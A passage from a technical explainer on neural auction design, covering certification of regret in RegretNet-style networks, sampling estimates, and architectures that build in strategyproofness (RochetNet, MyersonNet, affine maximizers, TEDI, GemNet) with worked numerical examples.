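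Curry and colleagues tried a second design that avoids the product. The network outputs a payment directly, and the training loss penalises any payment above the reported value of the allocation. The architecture no longer guarantees individual rationality, which now depends on the penalty, but another property becomes easier to check.

This made training unstable, so they used *distillation*. They first trained an ordinary RegretNet as a teacher, then trained the new network partly to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The resulting network charged honest bidders too much in about 5% of cases, by at most 0.0083. Discarding the sales in those cases reduced revenue by no more than about 1%.

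They also trained some networks to need fewer switches, by adding a loss term that encourages each unit's input to be always positive or always negative over the whole range of possible bids. Such a unit has no kink in that range, so the solver can treat it as linear.

### What the certificates found

The table gives averages over random profiles with values between 0 and 1. With two bidders, the figures are for the first bidder.

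| Bidders, items | Individual rationality | Trained to need fewer switches | Solving time per profile | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | built in | no | 25.6 s | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 1, 2 | built in | yes | 7.2 s | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1, 2 | penalised | yes | 0.034 s | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2, 2 | built in | no | 13.9 s | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 2, 2 | built in | yes | 5.8 s | 0.008 | 0.013 |
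| 2, 2 | penalised | yes | 5.5 s | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Curry and colleagues' search found roughly 60 to 80% of the certified regret in most cases, and 53% in the worst. They ran the search and computed the certificates on different random profiles (3,000 and 1,000 respectively), but with samples this large, chance can't explain most of the gap. Some of the gap probably comes from their choice of search, which took 1,000 steps from the truthful report alone, whereas RegretNet's original test used 1,000 starting reports.

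The best lie was often far from the truthful report, even when it gained little. A search close to that report would miss such lies.

Penalising violations of individual rationality cut the solving time about 200-fold with one bidder but made little difference for the first of two bidders. Larger auctions took longer, mainly when they had more items. Solving took an average of 5 seconds with three bidders and two items, 72 seconds with three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. Extra items enlarge the space of possible lies because a lie contains one bid per item, while extra bidders don't enlarge it because their bids stay fixed. Curry and colleagues could not explain why two bidders took longer than three when there were three items, but suggest that the particular networks may be responsible.

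Three items is far fewer than the ten in the searches above. The certified networks are also worse auctions. With two bidders and two items, their certified regret is between 0.011 and 0.014, while the guided search of You and colleagues found 0.00026 in the original RegretNet, about a fiftieth as much. Curry and colleagues don't know whether the new architecture or their tuning is the cause. Neither network gives a seller both low regret and a certificate, because the original RegretNet, which has the lower measured regret, uses softmax and smooth activation functions that this method can't encode exactly.

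### One profile at a time

Each certificate covers every lie one bidder could tell at a single profile. It does not cover even a nearby profile, where the bidder has slightly different values or the rivals make slightly different bids. Profiles form a continuous space, so a thousand certificates cover only a thousand points in it.

The 1,000 certified regrets give a precise estimate of average regret. With two bidders, built-in individual rationality and fewer switches, they average 0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the average's sampling error is only about 0.0005. But some profiles had a regret of around 0.1, several times the average, and others may be worse. If 1,000 random profiles all have regret below some level, a seller can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all profiles exceed it, but won't know by how much.

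Checking a fine grid of profiles would not solve this. Two bidders and two items give four values, so a grid with 100 levels per value has 100 million profiles. At 5.8 seconds per profile, certifying one bidder would take about 18 years on one machine, and the profiles between grid points would still be unchecked.

The alternative is to let the solver vary the true values and the rivals' bids as well as the lie. The program then needs two copies of the network, one for the truthful report and one for the lie. It also has to multiply the bidder's true value by its chance of winning, and both are now variables. For a single item, the allocation rule provides a shortcut, which *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* uses to verify small networks over the whole range of bids.

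Every certificate also assumes a range of bids, here from 0 to 1. An and Du warn that truthfulness can break down when values shift away from the training distribution, or when participants have strategies that were not included in training. A seller can refuse bids outside the range, but a certificate that covers lies by a single bidder does not cover two bidders who coordinate their lies.

### What samples can and cannot measure

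A seller who has only data on past bidders may want a measure between regret at one profile and regret at all of them. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, estimate how much a bidder who doesn't know the others' bids can expect to gain by lying, averaging over those bids and then taking the worst case over the bidder's own value.

The choice of measure changes the answer a great deal. Take a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose Ben bids truthfully:

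- If Anna's value is 1 and Ben's bid is 0, and she knows it, she can gain almost 1 by lying. This is the worst case, which strategyproofness requires to be zero.
- If her value is 1 and she doesn't know Ben's bid, her best lie is 1/2. It wins half the time and gains 1/4 on average. Balcan and colleagues estimate this quantity.
- If she always knows Ben's bid, and her own value varies too, her gain averages 1/6. This is the average regret that papers on RegretNet report.

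Balcan and colleagues estimate the second quantity using a grid of possible values. For each pair of a true value and a false report on the grid, they compute the average gain over a sample of the others' bids, then take the largest average. But the best lie may fall between grid points. In a first-price auction, Anna's utility jumps when her bid passes Ben's, so the grid could miss a large gain even if its points are close together.

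Averaging over the sample removes most of this danger. If the sample contains 1,000 of Ben's bids spread over the range from 0 to 1, shifting Anna's report by 0.001 moves it past about one of them, so her average utility barely changes. Balcan and colleagues prove that the jumps are spread out like this for several familiar auctions, including first-price auctions and the generalised second-price auctions used to sell advertising slots. The error of the estimate then shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

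Their theorems don't cover neural networks. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of items, so ten items are as much of a problem as in an exhaustive search. They also rule out using samples to measure the worst case over everyone's values, because the worst profile may hardly ever occur.

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, a study of people who leave their bidding to a software agent, Dube (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. The proposal is to compute the gain from lying at each sampled profile by a method that can't understate it, then apply a statistical bound to the sample. The first step is necessary because missing a profitable lie causes an error that, in Dube's words, "no concentration bound repairs".

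Applied to the certified two-bidder network above, the recipe gives an average regret of at most about 0.014 with 95% confidence. Dube also accepts a search from many starting points for the first step, which is too lenient because such a search can miss the best lie. Only an exact method makes the final figure an upper bound.

### Faster proofs, and looking inside

Dube proves that deciding whether a mechanism is exactly strategyproof is coNP-hard when the mechanism is given as a compact description, such as a program. No method can therefore be fast in every case unless the conjecture that P differs from NP is false. This result concerns the worst case, so faster methods may still be possible for the networks that people actually train. Curry and colleagues called their solver "relatively naive" and expected techniques from image classification to speed it up.

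*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a newer verifier, which proves that a function stays positive everywhere in a box of inputs. It replaces each non-linear step with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For a ReLU whose input lies between −3 and 5, the upper line runs from 0 at −3 to 5 at 5. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of up to 1.875, although the true output is 0. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones, where the lines fit more closely. It can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once on a graphics processor.

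Regret fits this format, because certifying that a bidder can gain less than 0.01 at a given profile would mean showing that 0.01 minus the gain from lying is positive for every report in the range. However, the tutorial applies the tool to control systems, and the sparsemax step and the payment product would each need good bounds. In November 2026 Kong and colleagues still wrote that formal verification "struggles to scale", and the work they cite on certifying auction networks is the 2020 paper by Curry and colleagues.

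Kong and colleagues instead examine a network's internal workings. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of a CITransNet, trained for two bidders and five items, into 512 features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each internal state with a few active features from a large set. The researchers then weakened or strengthened one feature at a time and observed the auction's results. For 165 features, the linked outcome, such as revenue or a bidder's utility, moved steadily in the expected direction.

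They also repeated the search for profitable lies at each setting. Strengthening a feature significantly raised the measured regret for 26 of the 165 features and lowered it for 17. Doubling the strength of one feature linked to bidder utility added 0.033 to average regret. This test could help a designer find which parts of a network make lying profitable, which neither a lower bound nor a certificate shows.

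The increases are solid evidence because each rests on lies that the search found. The decreases are weaker evidence, since a change in the network might have made lies harder to find without making them less profitable. Kong et al. used 200 steps of size 0.001 from each starting report. CITransNet's original test used the same number and size of steps, and You et al. found about six times as much regret as that test had measured in an auction with two bidders and five items.

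## How can truthfulness be built into the network itself?

A designer can avoid searching for profitable lies by choosing a form of auction in which they can't exist. One theorem describes every such form. Auction researchers usually credit it to the economist Peter Hammond, who published a version in 1979. It states that a rule is a strategyproof auction if it meets three conditions:

- Each bidder's menu may depend on the other bidders' reports, but not on its own.
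- Each bidder receives the menu entry that is best for it according to its report.
- The entries that the bidders receive are feasible together.

The proof is the same as for RochetNet. Once the other bidders' reports are fixed, Anna's menu is fixed too, and reporting honestly gets her the best entry on it.

A first-price auction fails the menu condition, because the price of the painting on Anna's menu is her own bid.

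The converse of the theorem also holds, so every strategyproof auction can be written as a set of menus. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) calls this converse the "taxation principle". In any strategyproof auction, once the others' reports are fixed, we can list every outcome Anna could obtain with some report, along with what she would pay. Two reports that lead to the same outcome must cost the same, or she would always submit the cheaper one. Her honest report must get her the best entry on the list, or she would gain by submitting the report that does. A designer who searches only among menus therefore excludes no strategyproof auction.

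The difficulty is keeping the allocation feasible. With a single bidder, any menu works as long as no entry allocates more than the seller has. With several bidders, their best entries can together exceed what the seller has, as can happen in GemNet. The networks below avoid this in different ways.

### A menu for two items

Suppose one bidder has additive values for two items, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Dütting and colleagues credit the optimal auction for this case to Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent (2006). Its menu offers either item for 2/3, or both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. A bidder who values the items at 0.5 and 0.6 compares these options:

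| Entry | Price | Value to the bidder | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First item | 0.667 | 0.5 | −0.167 |
| Second item | 0.667 | 0.6 | −0.067 |
| Both items | 0.862 | 1.1 | 0.238 |

An honest report gets the bidder both items. A lie can at most move it to another row. If it reports 0.3 and 0.5 to seem less willing to pay, the values total less than 0.862, the price of both items, and it receives nothing. If it reports 0.1 and 0.9, the second item alone looks best, and the bidder pays 0.667 for something worth 0.6 to it. If it reports 1 and 1, it receives both items at the same price as with an honest report.

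A random bidder buys nothing a third of the time, one item about 13% of the time and both about 54% of the time, so the seller earns about 0.55 on average. Selling each item separately at its best price, 1/2, would earn 0.50. A seller who charged 1.50 for the pair would earn less, but the bidder would still have no reason to lie.

### Learning the menu

RochetNet stores a menu of this kind with J entries, and each entry may be a lottery. Entry j gives the bidder a chance wⱼₖ of receiving item k, at a price of −βⱼ. A bidder with values v who reports honestly has utility

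u(v) = max(0, w₁·v + β₁, …, w_J·v + β_J)

The 0 stands for taking nothing and paying nothing, so an honest bidder can't end up worse off by taking part. A squashing function keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The parameters can otherwise take any values, and the auction will still be strategyproof and individually rational for one bidder.

The network is named after the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. In 1987 he proved that a utility function u comes from some strategyproof single-bidder auction exactly when it is convex, never falls as a value rises, and never changes by more than the total change in the values. Each entry's utility is a linear function of the values, so its graph is a plane. The maximum of several planes is a convex surface, shaped like a bowl with flat facets.

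The surface determines the auction. Its slopes are the bidder's chances of receiving each item, and the payment is the value of what the bidder receives minus u. In the example, the surface at values of 0.5 and 0.6 is v₁ + v₂ − 0.862. Both slopes are 1, so the bidder gets both items and pays 1.1 − 0.238 = 0.862.

Convexity rules out profitable lies for a geometric reason. A bidder with values v who reports r receives the chances and the price that belong to r. Its utility is

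u(r) + (slopes at r) · (v − r)

Reporting r when the true value is v yields a utility equal to the height, at v, of the plane tangent to the surface u at r. A convex surface never falls below its tangent planes, so lying yields at most u(v), the utility of reporting truthfully.

A small change in price can make a bidder switch entries, which makes the revenue from that bidder jump and hard to optimize with gradient methods. During training, RochetNet therefore approximates the bidder's choice with a softmax over 1,000 times each entry's utility, which puts nearly all the weight on the best entry. The finished auction assigns the best entry exactly. The guarantee requires this, because a bidder who received the softmax mixture could sometimes gain a little by misreporting.

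Dütting and colleagues ran each of their RochetNet experiments in less than ten minutes, and in the five two-item cases with known optima, the revenue was within 0.1% of optimal. RochetNet also handles *unit-demand* bidders, who want at most one item, if the chances in each entry add up to at most 1.

RochetNet is limited by the number of entries in its menu. Hertrich, Tao and Végh (2023), in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design*, point out that even with two items and one bidder, the optimal menu can need infinitely many entries. A finite menu with enough entries can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes, and a fairly small number may be enough. In one test where the optimum required an infinite menu, RochetNet had 10,000 entries available and the simulated bidders chose only 59 of them.

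Building in truthfulness doesn't guarantee good revenue, because training could still settle on a poor menu. Hertrich and colleagues studied why this seems to happen rarely. Suppose two trained menus, each with K entries besides "nothing", could each be cut to about √K entries and still contain the bidder's preferred choice with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove that a continuous path of menus then connects the two, and that revenue along the path never falls more than ε below that of the lower-revenue menu (with values scaled so that the items together are worth at most 1). The menu with 59 active entries is small enough, since K is 10,000 and √K is 100.

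The path makes it less likely that training gets trapped, though Hertrich and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that training succeeds. They found a case with two separate peaks when the menu had only one entry besides "nothing". They advise enlarging the menu and training again if the result is poor.

Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo published a similar network, MenuNet, in 2019. It also learns a list of lotteries and prices for a single bidder, and it is strategyproof for the same reason, whatever its parameters. According to Hertrich and colleagues, the two networks differ in how they are trained, with RochetNet repeatedly drawing random values and MenuNet dividing the range of possible values into a grid. Such a grid grows quickly with the number of items, since ten levels for each of ten items give ten billion combinations.

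Dütting and colleagues note that MenuNet's approach extends to bidders whose utility isn't linear. The menu argument still holds for them because it depends only on each bidder receiving its favourite entry. The convex surface is a convenient way to describe the linear case.

### One item, several bidders

When several bidders compete for one item, the designer can avoid collisions by choosing the winner first and then working out the menus. Without lotteries, each bidder's menu lets her either pay nothing and get nothing or buy the item at a threshold price set by the others' bids. A rule for choosing the winner produces such menus if it is *monotone*, meaning that a winner who raises her bid still wins. Myerson's payment rule then charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

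Dütting and colleagues built truthfulness into a network called MyersonNet. It converts each bid into a score using an increasing function that it learns separately for each bidder. The bidder with the highest score wins if that score is positive, and pays the bid at which her score would have tied with the next highest score, or with zero if no rival has a positive score.

Suppose Anna's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Ben's between 0 and 2. Myerson's theory gives the best scores as 2b − 1 for Anna and 2b − 2 for Ben, where b is the bid. If Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 1.2, their scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Anna wins with the lower bid and pays 0.7, the bid that would have given her a score of 0.4. Ben gets a lower score than Anna for the same bid, which puts pressure on him to bid more, since he can afford to. He still gains nothing by lying, because to win he would have to bid more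 than 1.3 and pay 1.3 for something worth 1.2 to him.

MyersonNet keeps each score function increasing by building it from linear functions with positive slopes. It sorts these into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum across groups. The result is still increasing, and with enough linear functions it can approximate essentially any continuous increasing function. The score function is also easy to invert, which is necessary for converting a rival's score back into a price.

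Every setting of the parameters therefore gives a strategyproof, individually rational auction for one item and any number of bidders. When bidders' values are independent, these auctions can come very close to the optimal revenue. For some distributions, the optimal score is flat over a range of bids, which strictly increasing functions can only approximate. In the one such case that Dütting and colleagues tried, the network earned 2.355, compared with an optimum of 2.368.

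Correlated values are a more serious problem. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* describes a bidder who is worth almost nothing as a customer but whose value carries information about a rival. Suppose Ben values the painting at either 0 or one cent, with equal probability, and Anna values it at 8 when Ben's value is 0 and at 4 when it is one cent. The seller could offer it to Anna for 8 when Ben bids 0 and for 4 when he bids a cent, and earn 6 on average. This is strategyproof, since Anna's price depends only on Ben's bid and Ben never gets anything. MyersonNet can't represent this auction, because a higher bid from Ben can only raise his score, which can't lower Anna's price. The best it can earn here is about 4.

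Huo, Zheng and Wu, in *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions*, let every bid affect every score. Without restrictions, a higher bid from Anna could raise Ben's score more than her own. She could then lose by bidding more, and the rule would not be monotone. Their network, the Conditional Auction Net (CAN), restricts the weights so that a bidder's score never falls when their own bid rises and never rises when someone else's bid rises, so if Anna is ahead and raises her bid, she stays ahead. "Nobody" also has a score, which no bid can raise, so the reserve price can rise or fall as the others' bids rise.

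In Huo and colleagues' example, a third bidder's small bid indicates which of two strong bidders is likely to have a high value. When bidder C bids 0.1, A's value is 1 in 90% of cases and B's value is 2 in 60%. When C bids 0.2, A and B swap roles. If A and B both bid 1 and C bids 0.1, the optimal auction gives the item to A. B then can't win with a bid of 1, so the seller can charge B the full 2 when B's value is 2. If C bids 0.2 instead, B should win. MyersonNet picks the same winner in both cases because it ranks A and B by their own bids alone, whereas CAN can change the winner.

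CAN's restriction is sufficient for truthfulness but stronger than necessary. A winner's score may fall as her bid rises, as long as her rivals' scores fall enough to keep her ahead. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* reports a case where the optimal auction lies outside CAN's family for this reason. It also finds that networks with CAN's restriction earn less on its test distributions than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. The paper instead uses an unrestricted network and checks afterwards that the result is monotone.

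### Several items and several bidders

*Affine maximizers* avoid collisions by making a single choice for everyone. The auction has a list of outcomes, each specifying what every bidder gets. It gives each bidder i a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome a a boost b(a), and picks the outcome with the highest score:

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(a) + b(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is bidder i's reported value for its share of outcome a. To set bidder i's payment, the auction finds Mᵢ, the highest score any outcome could reach without bidder i's term in the sum. The price of outcome a to bidder i is

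[Mᵢ − Σₗ wₗvₗ(a) − b(a)] / wᵢ

where the sum covers the other bidders only. None of this depends on bidder i's own report, so it meets the menu condition.

Subtracting that price from the bidder's value gives its utility from outcome a:

[score(a) − Mᵢ] / wᵢ

For a given bidder, Mᵢ and wᵢ are the same for every outcome, so the outcome with the highest score also gives that bidder the highest utility. Each bidder has its own menu and prices, but all bidders prefer the same outcome, which is feasible because the list contains only feasible outcomes.

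Suppose that Anna values the painting at 8 and Ben values it at 5, as before. Ben's weight is 1.5, Anna's is 1, and keeping the painting has a boost of 6:

| Outcome | Score | Anna's price | Anna's utility | Ben's price | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gets it | 8 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben gets it | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.33 | −0.33 |
| Nobody gets it | 6 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

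Anna and Ben both do best in the first row. Anna pays 7.50, compared with 5 in the second-price auction, because Ben's extra weight makes him a stronger competitor. But that weight can reduce the seller's revenue when Anna's value is lower. If it were 7, Ben would win and pay 7/1.5, about 4.67, which is less than the 5 Anna would pay for the painting in the second-price auction. The boost of 6 sets reserve prices of 6 for Anna and 4 for Ben.

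With several items, boosts can also favour outcomes that give one bidder a bundle. With only one bidder, of weight 1, each boost is the negative of a price, and the affine maximizer becomes RochetNet. Boosts of 0, −0.667, −0.667 and −0.862 reproduce the two-item menu above.

Researchers had tuned weights and boosts for years before neural networks were used, usually with a list of outcomes that included every way of assigning whole items. That list has (n + 1)^m outcomes for n bidders and m items, or about a million with three bidders and ten items. In their work on affine maximizers, Curry and colleagues fixed the length of the list at 2,048 or 4,096 outcomes and used training to choose the outcomes, including lotteries.

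In one trained auction, Curry and colleagues found that 100,000 random value profiles produced only ten of the 2,048 outcomes. Unlike RegretNet, such an auction can be printed on a page as a list of its ten outcomes and their boosts, which a bidder can use to check why it won or lost.

Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, extend this approach with AMenuNet. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the outcomes, weights and boosts from public information about the bidders and items. The auction uses the bids only afterwards, to score the outcomes. No bid passes through the network, so bidders can't change its output by lying, and the designer can make it as complicated as they like. Its number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the auction, so it can run auctions with more bidders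 or items than it was trained on.

The information must be outside the bidder's control. If it includes past bids, a bidder may gain by lying today to get a better menu next time, even though each auction taken separately is strategyproof.

With positive weights, every setting of these networks' parameters gives a strategyproof and individually rational auction for any number of bidders and items. However, the networks can't represent every such auction. For example, one rule for auctioning a single painting, with values between 0 and 1, gives it to Anna if her bid exceeds the square of Ben's. She then pays that square, so if Ben bids 0.6, she can win the painting for 0.36. Otherwise Ben wins and pays the square root of Anna's bid. The rule is monotone for both bidders and therefore strategyproof, but no affine maximizer can reproduce it. On a graph of the two bids, an affine maximizer separates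 Anna's wins from Ben's with a straight line, and this rule needs a curve.

A theorem by Kevin Roberts (1979) seems to contradict this, since it shows that every strategyproof mechanism is an affine maximizer. However, it assumes that participants may assign any values to the outcomes, including negative values and values that depend on what others receive. Curry and colleagues point out that auctions break this assumption, because extra items never make a bidder worse off and a bidder who gets nothing has a value of zero. They mention a later result that, under certain conditions, truthful rules for many auctions are "almost" affine maximizers. They found little research on how much revenue the restriction can cost, despite decades of work on these auctions.

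In settings where only affine maximizers are truthful, the loss can be severe. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* studies a type of auction for many identical units, where the goal is to maximise the bidders' total value. A fast algorithm that ignores incentives can get as close to the optimum as desired, but the paper proves that no fast, deterministic, truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of it, however small. The obstacle is computing time, because an affine maximizer has to find the highest-scoring outcome exactly, and an approximate answer could let bidders gain by lying.

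### From a list to a price function

Every network that stores its menu as a list can run out of entries. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one buyer and ten goods, each worth either 0 or 1 to the buyer with equal probability. The seller does best by charging 1 for each good, which earns 5 on average. A formula can represent this menu with only ten prices, but a list needs an entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of goods the buyer might want.

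Their method, TEDI, learns a function that prices any combination x of probabilities of receiving the goods. The function may also depend on the other bidders' reports. TEDI subtracts the price of receiving nothing from every price, so staying out is free. A solver then finds the x that maximises v·x minus the price, and the bidder receives the goods with those probabilities. This is a menu with infinitely many entries, and the same proof of truthfulness applies as for a menu with four entries.

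TEDI requires the price function to be convex in x. This excludes no truthful mechanism, and an example with one good shows why. Suppose the good costs 0.6 and a 50% chance of getting it costs 0.4, more than half the full price. A bidder with value v would gain 0.5v − 0.4 from the lottery. That is less than half of v − 0.6, the gain from buying the good outright, so either buying it outright or buying nothing is better, and nobody chooses the lottery. If the lottery's price were lowered to 0.3, the price function would be convex and still no bidder would strictly prefer the lottery. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that every truthful mechanism in their setting matches a menu with convex prices. They also prove that their network can approximate any continuous price function that is convex in x.

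Convexity makes the best entry easy to find because the bidder's utility then has no lower peaks where a solver could get stuck, unlike the utility that RegretNet's search climbs. The guarantee still depends on the solver's precision. If the solver stops at an entry whose utility is within 0.0001 of the best, the bidder's regret can be as high as 0.0001. A finite list avoids this error because a computer can compare its entries directly.

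RochetNet's softmax over entries doesn't work for an infinite menu, so TEDI trains on random samples. For each bidder it keeps two sample outcomes, favoring those with higher utility for the bidder when it draws them. If the seller earns more from one of the two, the update makes that outcome more attractive to the bidder relative to the other, while a separate term pushes prices up in general. After each update, the samples move a few small, randomly perturbed steps towards higher utility. As training goes on, they concentrate around the bidder's best choice.

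When Ma and colleagues replaced the convex network with an ordinary one, revenue was zero in seven of eight settings, probably because the samples no longer converged to the bidder's best choice.

In the test with ten goods, TEDI earned more than 98% of the optimal revenue and MenuNet earned 81.1%. Ordinary affine-maximizer and menu networks would face the same shortage of entries. A version of TEDI with a finite list earned only about 70%, so the continuous menu accounts for much of the improvement. A simpler convex network earned slightly more than TEDI, at 99%, but did worse in most other settings. TEDI's advantage over MenuNet also depends on the distribution of values. When the ten values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, TEDI earned 3.462 and MenuNet 3.447, a difference of less than half a percent.

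TEDI handles several bidders by assuming unlimited supply, as with software or films, which the seller can copy. Any combination of bidders' choices is then feasible, and the seller only has to subtract the cost of production. Ma and colleagues state that TEDI can't be applied directly to auctions with only one of each item, because two bidders might choose the same one.

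## Can a nearly truthful network be made exactly truthful?

When there is only one of each item, the seller can't let every bidder choose freely from their own menu. Suppose Anna's menu offers the painting for half of Ben's bid, and Ben's offers it for half of Anna's. Neither can change their own price, so neither has a reason to lie. If Anna values the painting at 8 and Ben values it at 5, her price is 2.50 and his is 4. Both would choose to buy it, but the seller has only one painting to sell.

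The obvious remedy, scaling the allocations down after the bidders have chosen, gives Anna a reason to overbid, because her outcome then depends on what Ben chooses and her bid affects his choice. If each gets a 50% chance of the painting at half the price, Anna's utility is 0.5 × (8 − 2.50) = 2.75. If she bids 11 instead, Ben's price rises to 5.50 and he stops buying. Anna then gets the painting for certain at 2.50, and her utility is 5.50.

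Changing the prices can work. If each bidder's price is the other's full bid, only Anna buys, which gives the second-price auction. Wang and colleagues' network, GemNet, applies the same idea to several items. It learns menus that rarely lead bidders to choose the same item, then changes the menus' prices.

### Learning menus that rarely collide

GemNet has two networks for each bidder, and both take only the other bidders' bids as input. One produces the bundles on the menu, each a list of the bidder's chances of receiving each item, and the other produces their prices. A menu has 300 entries, or 1,000 if there are more than five items, and one entry always offers nothing for a price of 0. As in RochetNet, training approximates the bidder's choice with a softmax.

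The loss is −revenue + λ × (excess allocation). An item's excess is the amount by which the chances in the bidders' chosen entries add up to more than 1, less a small margin. If Anna's choice includes a 70% chance of the painting and Ben's a 50% chance, the excess is about 0.2. The weight λ starts at 0.1 and rises during training.

The penalty therefore now applies to infeasibility instead of untruthfulness, which makes violations much easier to measure. Checking a profile for a collision takes one sum per item, whereas checking it for a profitable lie means searching all the reports a bidder could make. GemNet's training needs no such search, so the penalty can't miss violations because a search was weak, although training still covers only a sample of profiles. With three bidders and two items, a typical run of 20,000 steps takes about 15 minutes.

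Some collisions remain. Wang and colleagues save the network at intervals, discard versions whose violations exceed 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the task, and keep the remaining version with the highest revenue.

### Raising prices

The repair then works through a grid of possible values. With two bidders, it only has to change Anna's menu:

1. Fix Ben's bid at a grid point, which also fixes Anna's menu.
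2. For each of Anna's values on the grid, work out Ben's menu and the entry he chooses from it.
3. Mark the entries on Anna's menu that would collide with his choice.
4. Find the smallest price changes that make Anna prefer, at each of her values, some entry that fits to every entry that collides.

In the example with half-price menus, suppose Ben bids 5. He buys whenever half of Anna's bid is less than 5, so her price has to rise from 2.50 to 10 to stop her from buying at any value below 10. After the same repair for each of Ben's bids, Anna wins if she bids more than twice as much as Ben. At values of 8 and 5, Ben gets the painting for 4. The auction is now strategyproof, but it favours Ben heavily because the repair changed only Anna's menu. Menus that already avoid most collisions need much smaller changes.

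Step 4 is a mixed-integer program whose binary variables record which entry Anna prefers at each value. It always has a solution, because it can price every entry so high that she takes nothing. With more than two bidders, the repair handles them one at a time, using the new menus of the bidders already repaired. Anna can't trigger or avoid a price change by lying, because the changes to her menu depend only on the grid and the others' bids.

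Two bidders with two items and 100 levels per value need 10,000 programs, one for each pair of values Ben might have. Each program covers 10,000 pairs of values for Anna. Wang and colleagues use four shortcuts to reduce the average number of switches per program from 548,866 to 28:

| Shortcuts, added one at a time | Programs | Switches per program | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
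| Skip Ben's values where nothing collides | 3,527 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Hold most of Anna's choices fixed | 3,527 | 38,312 | 629 |
| Allow only price rises | 3,527 | 373 | 2.9 |
| Use fewer grid points where the menus change slowly | 3,527 | 28 | 1.1 |

Solved one after another, these programs would take about three years without the shortcuts and about an hour with them.

Holding choices fixed saves switches because the program no longer has to work out what Anna prefers. Wang and colleagues fix her choice at 95% of the values where her original choice fits. Allowing only price rises helps because typically more than 99% of the entries are worth less to Anna than they cost. If their prices can't fall, she will never choose them over taking nothing, so the program can leave them out.

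These savings depend on training leaving few collisions, so the penalty still matters even though the finished auction's guarantee doesn't require it. The number of programs also grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, because the grid has to cover the other bidders' values for every item.

### Between the grid points

Removing every collision on the grid can still leave collisions between grid points. Suppose the grid contains only whole numbers and Ben bids 5. A price of 9.01 for Anna looks high enough on this grid. If her value is 9, she doesn't buy, and if her value is 10, Ben's price is 5, so he gains nothing by buying. But if her value is 9.50, she buys at 9.01, and Ben also buys because his price is 4.75.

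GemNet uses *Lipschitz constants* to limit how much prices can change between grid points. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times the change in its input. Anna's original price is half of Ben's bid, so its constant is 1/2, and it moves by at most 0.25 if Ben's bid moves by 0.50. The repair adds the same amount to her price for all of Ben's bids near a grid point. Adding 8.25 for bids between 4.50 and 5.50 keeps her price at or above twice Ben's bid throughout that range, so no collision can occur there. When Ben bids 5, her price is 10.75, which includes a safety margin of 0.75 above twice his bid.

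The general method has two margins. Let ε be the distance between grid points, n the number of bidders, m the number of items, v_max the highest possible value of an item, and Lₐ and Lₚ the Lipschitz constants of the bundle and price networks. Then:

allocation margin = n · ε · Lₐ / 2

utility margin = Lₐ · (m · v_max · ε + m · ε²/2) + ε · Lₚ + ε

The allocation margin is spare room on each item, so small changes in the chosen bundles can't push the total allocated above 1. The utility margin is how much better a bidder's favourite entry must be than any other, so that it remains the favourite when values and prices change slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that if both margins hold at a grid point, no bidder's choice changes within half a grid step of it and no item is over-allocated there. These neighbourhoods cover the whole range of values, so the auction is always feasible. It is then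 exactly strategyproof by the menu theorem.

Training limits Lₐ by dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch its input. Lₐ then often lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001. With values between 0 and 1, the bundles on a menu therefore hardly depend on the other bidders' bids, and nearly all the adjustment happens in the prices.

However, the printed proof has a gap. It requires the utility margin, which is at least ε, to hold at every grid point. If a menu offers one painting at a price within the range of possible values, some grid value lies within half a step of that price. At that value, the utilities of buying and not buying differ by at most ε/2. The condition therefore fails for any such menu from which a bidder sometimes buys and sometimes doesn't. The shortcut that holds Anna's choices fixed avoids this problem because its printed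 constraint has no margin, but then the proof doesn't cover the points where the shortcut applies.

A weaker condition should be enough. The price of 10.75 prevents collisions even though Anna can still switch between buying and not buying. The gap doesn't affect the bidders' incentives, because the menus alone make honesty optimal. However, two bidders may occasionally choose the same item at values between grid points, and the seller can't resolve that on the spot by scaling down allocations without giving them a reason to lie.

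This doubt doesn't arise in the case Yao solved, where each value has only two possible levels and the grid contains every possible profile. When the higher level was 7, the repair raised GemNet's revenue from 12.708 to the optimum, 12.740.

### One item: imitate, verify, repair

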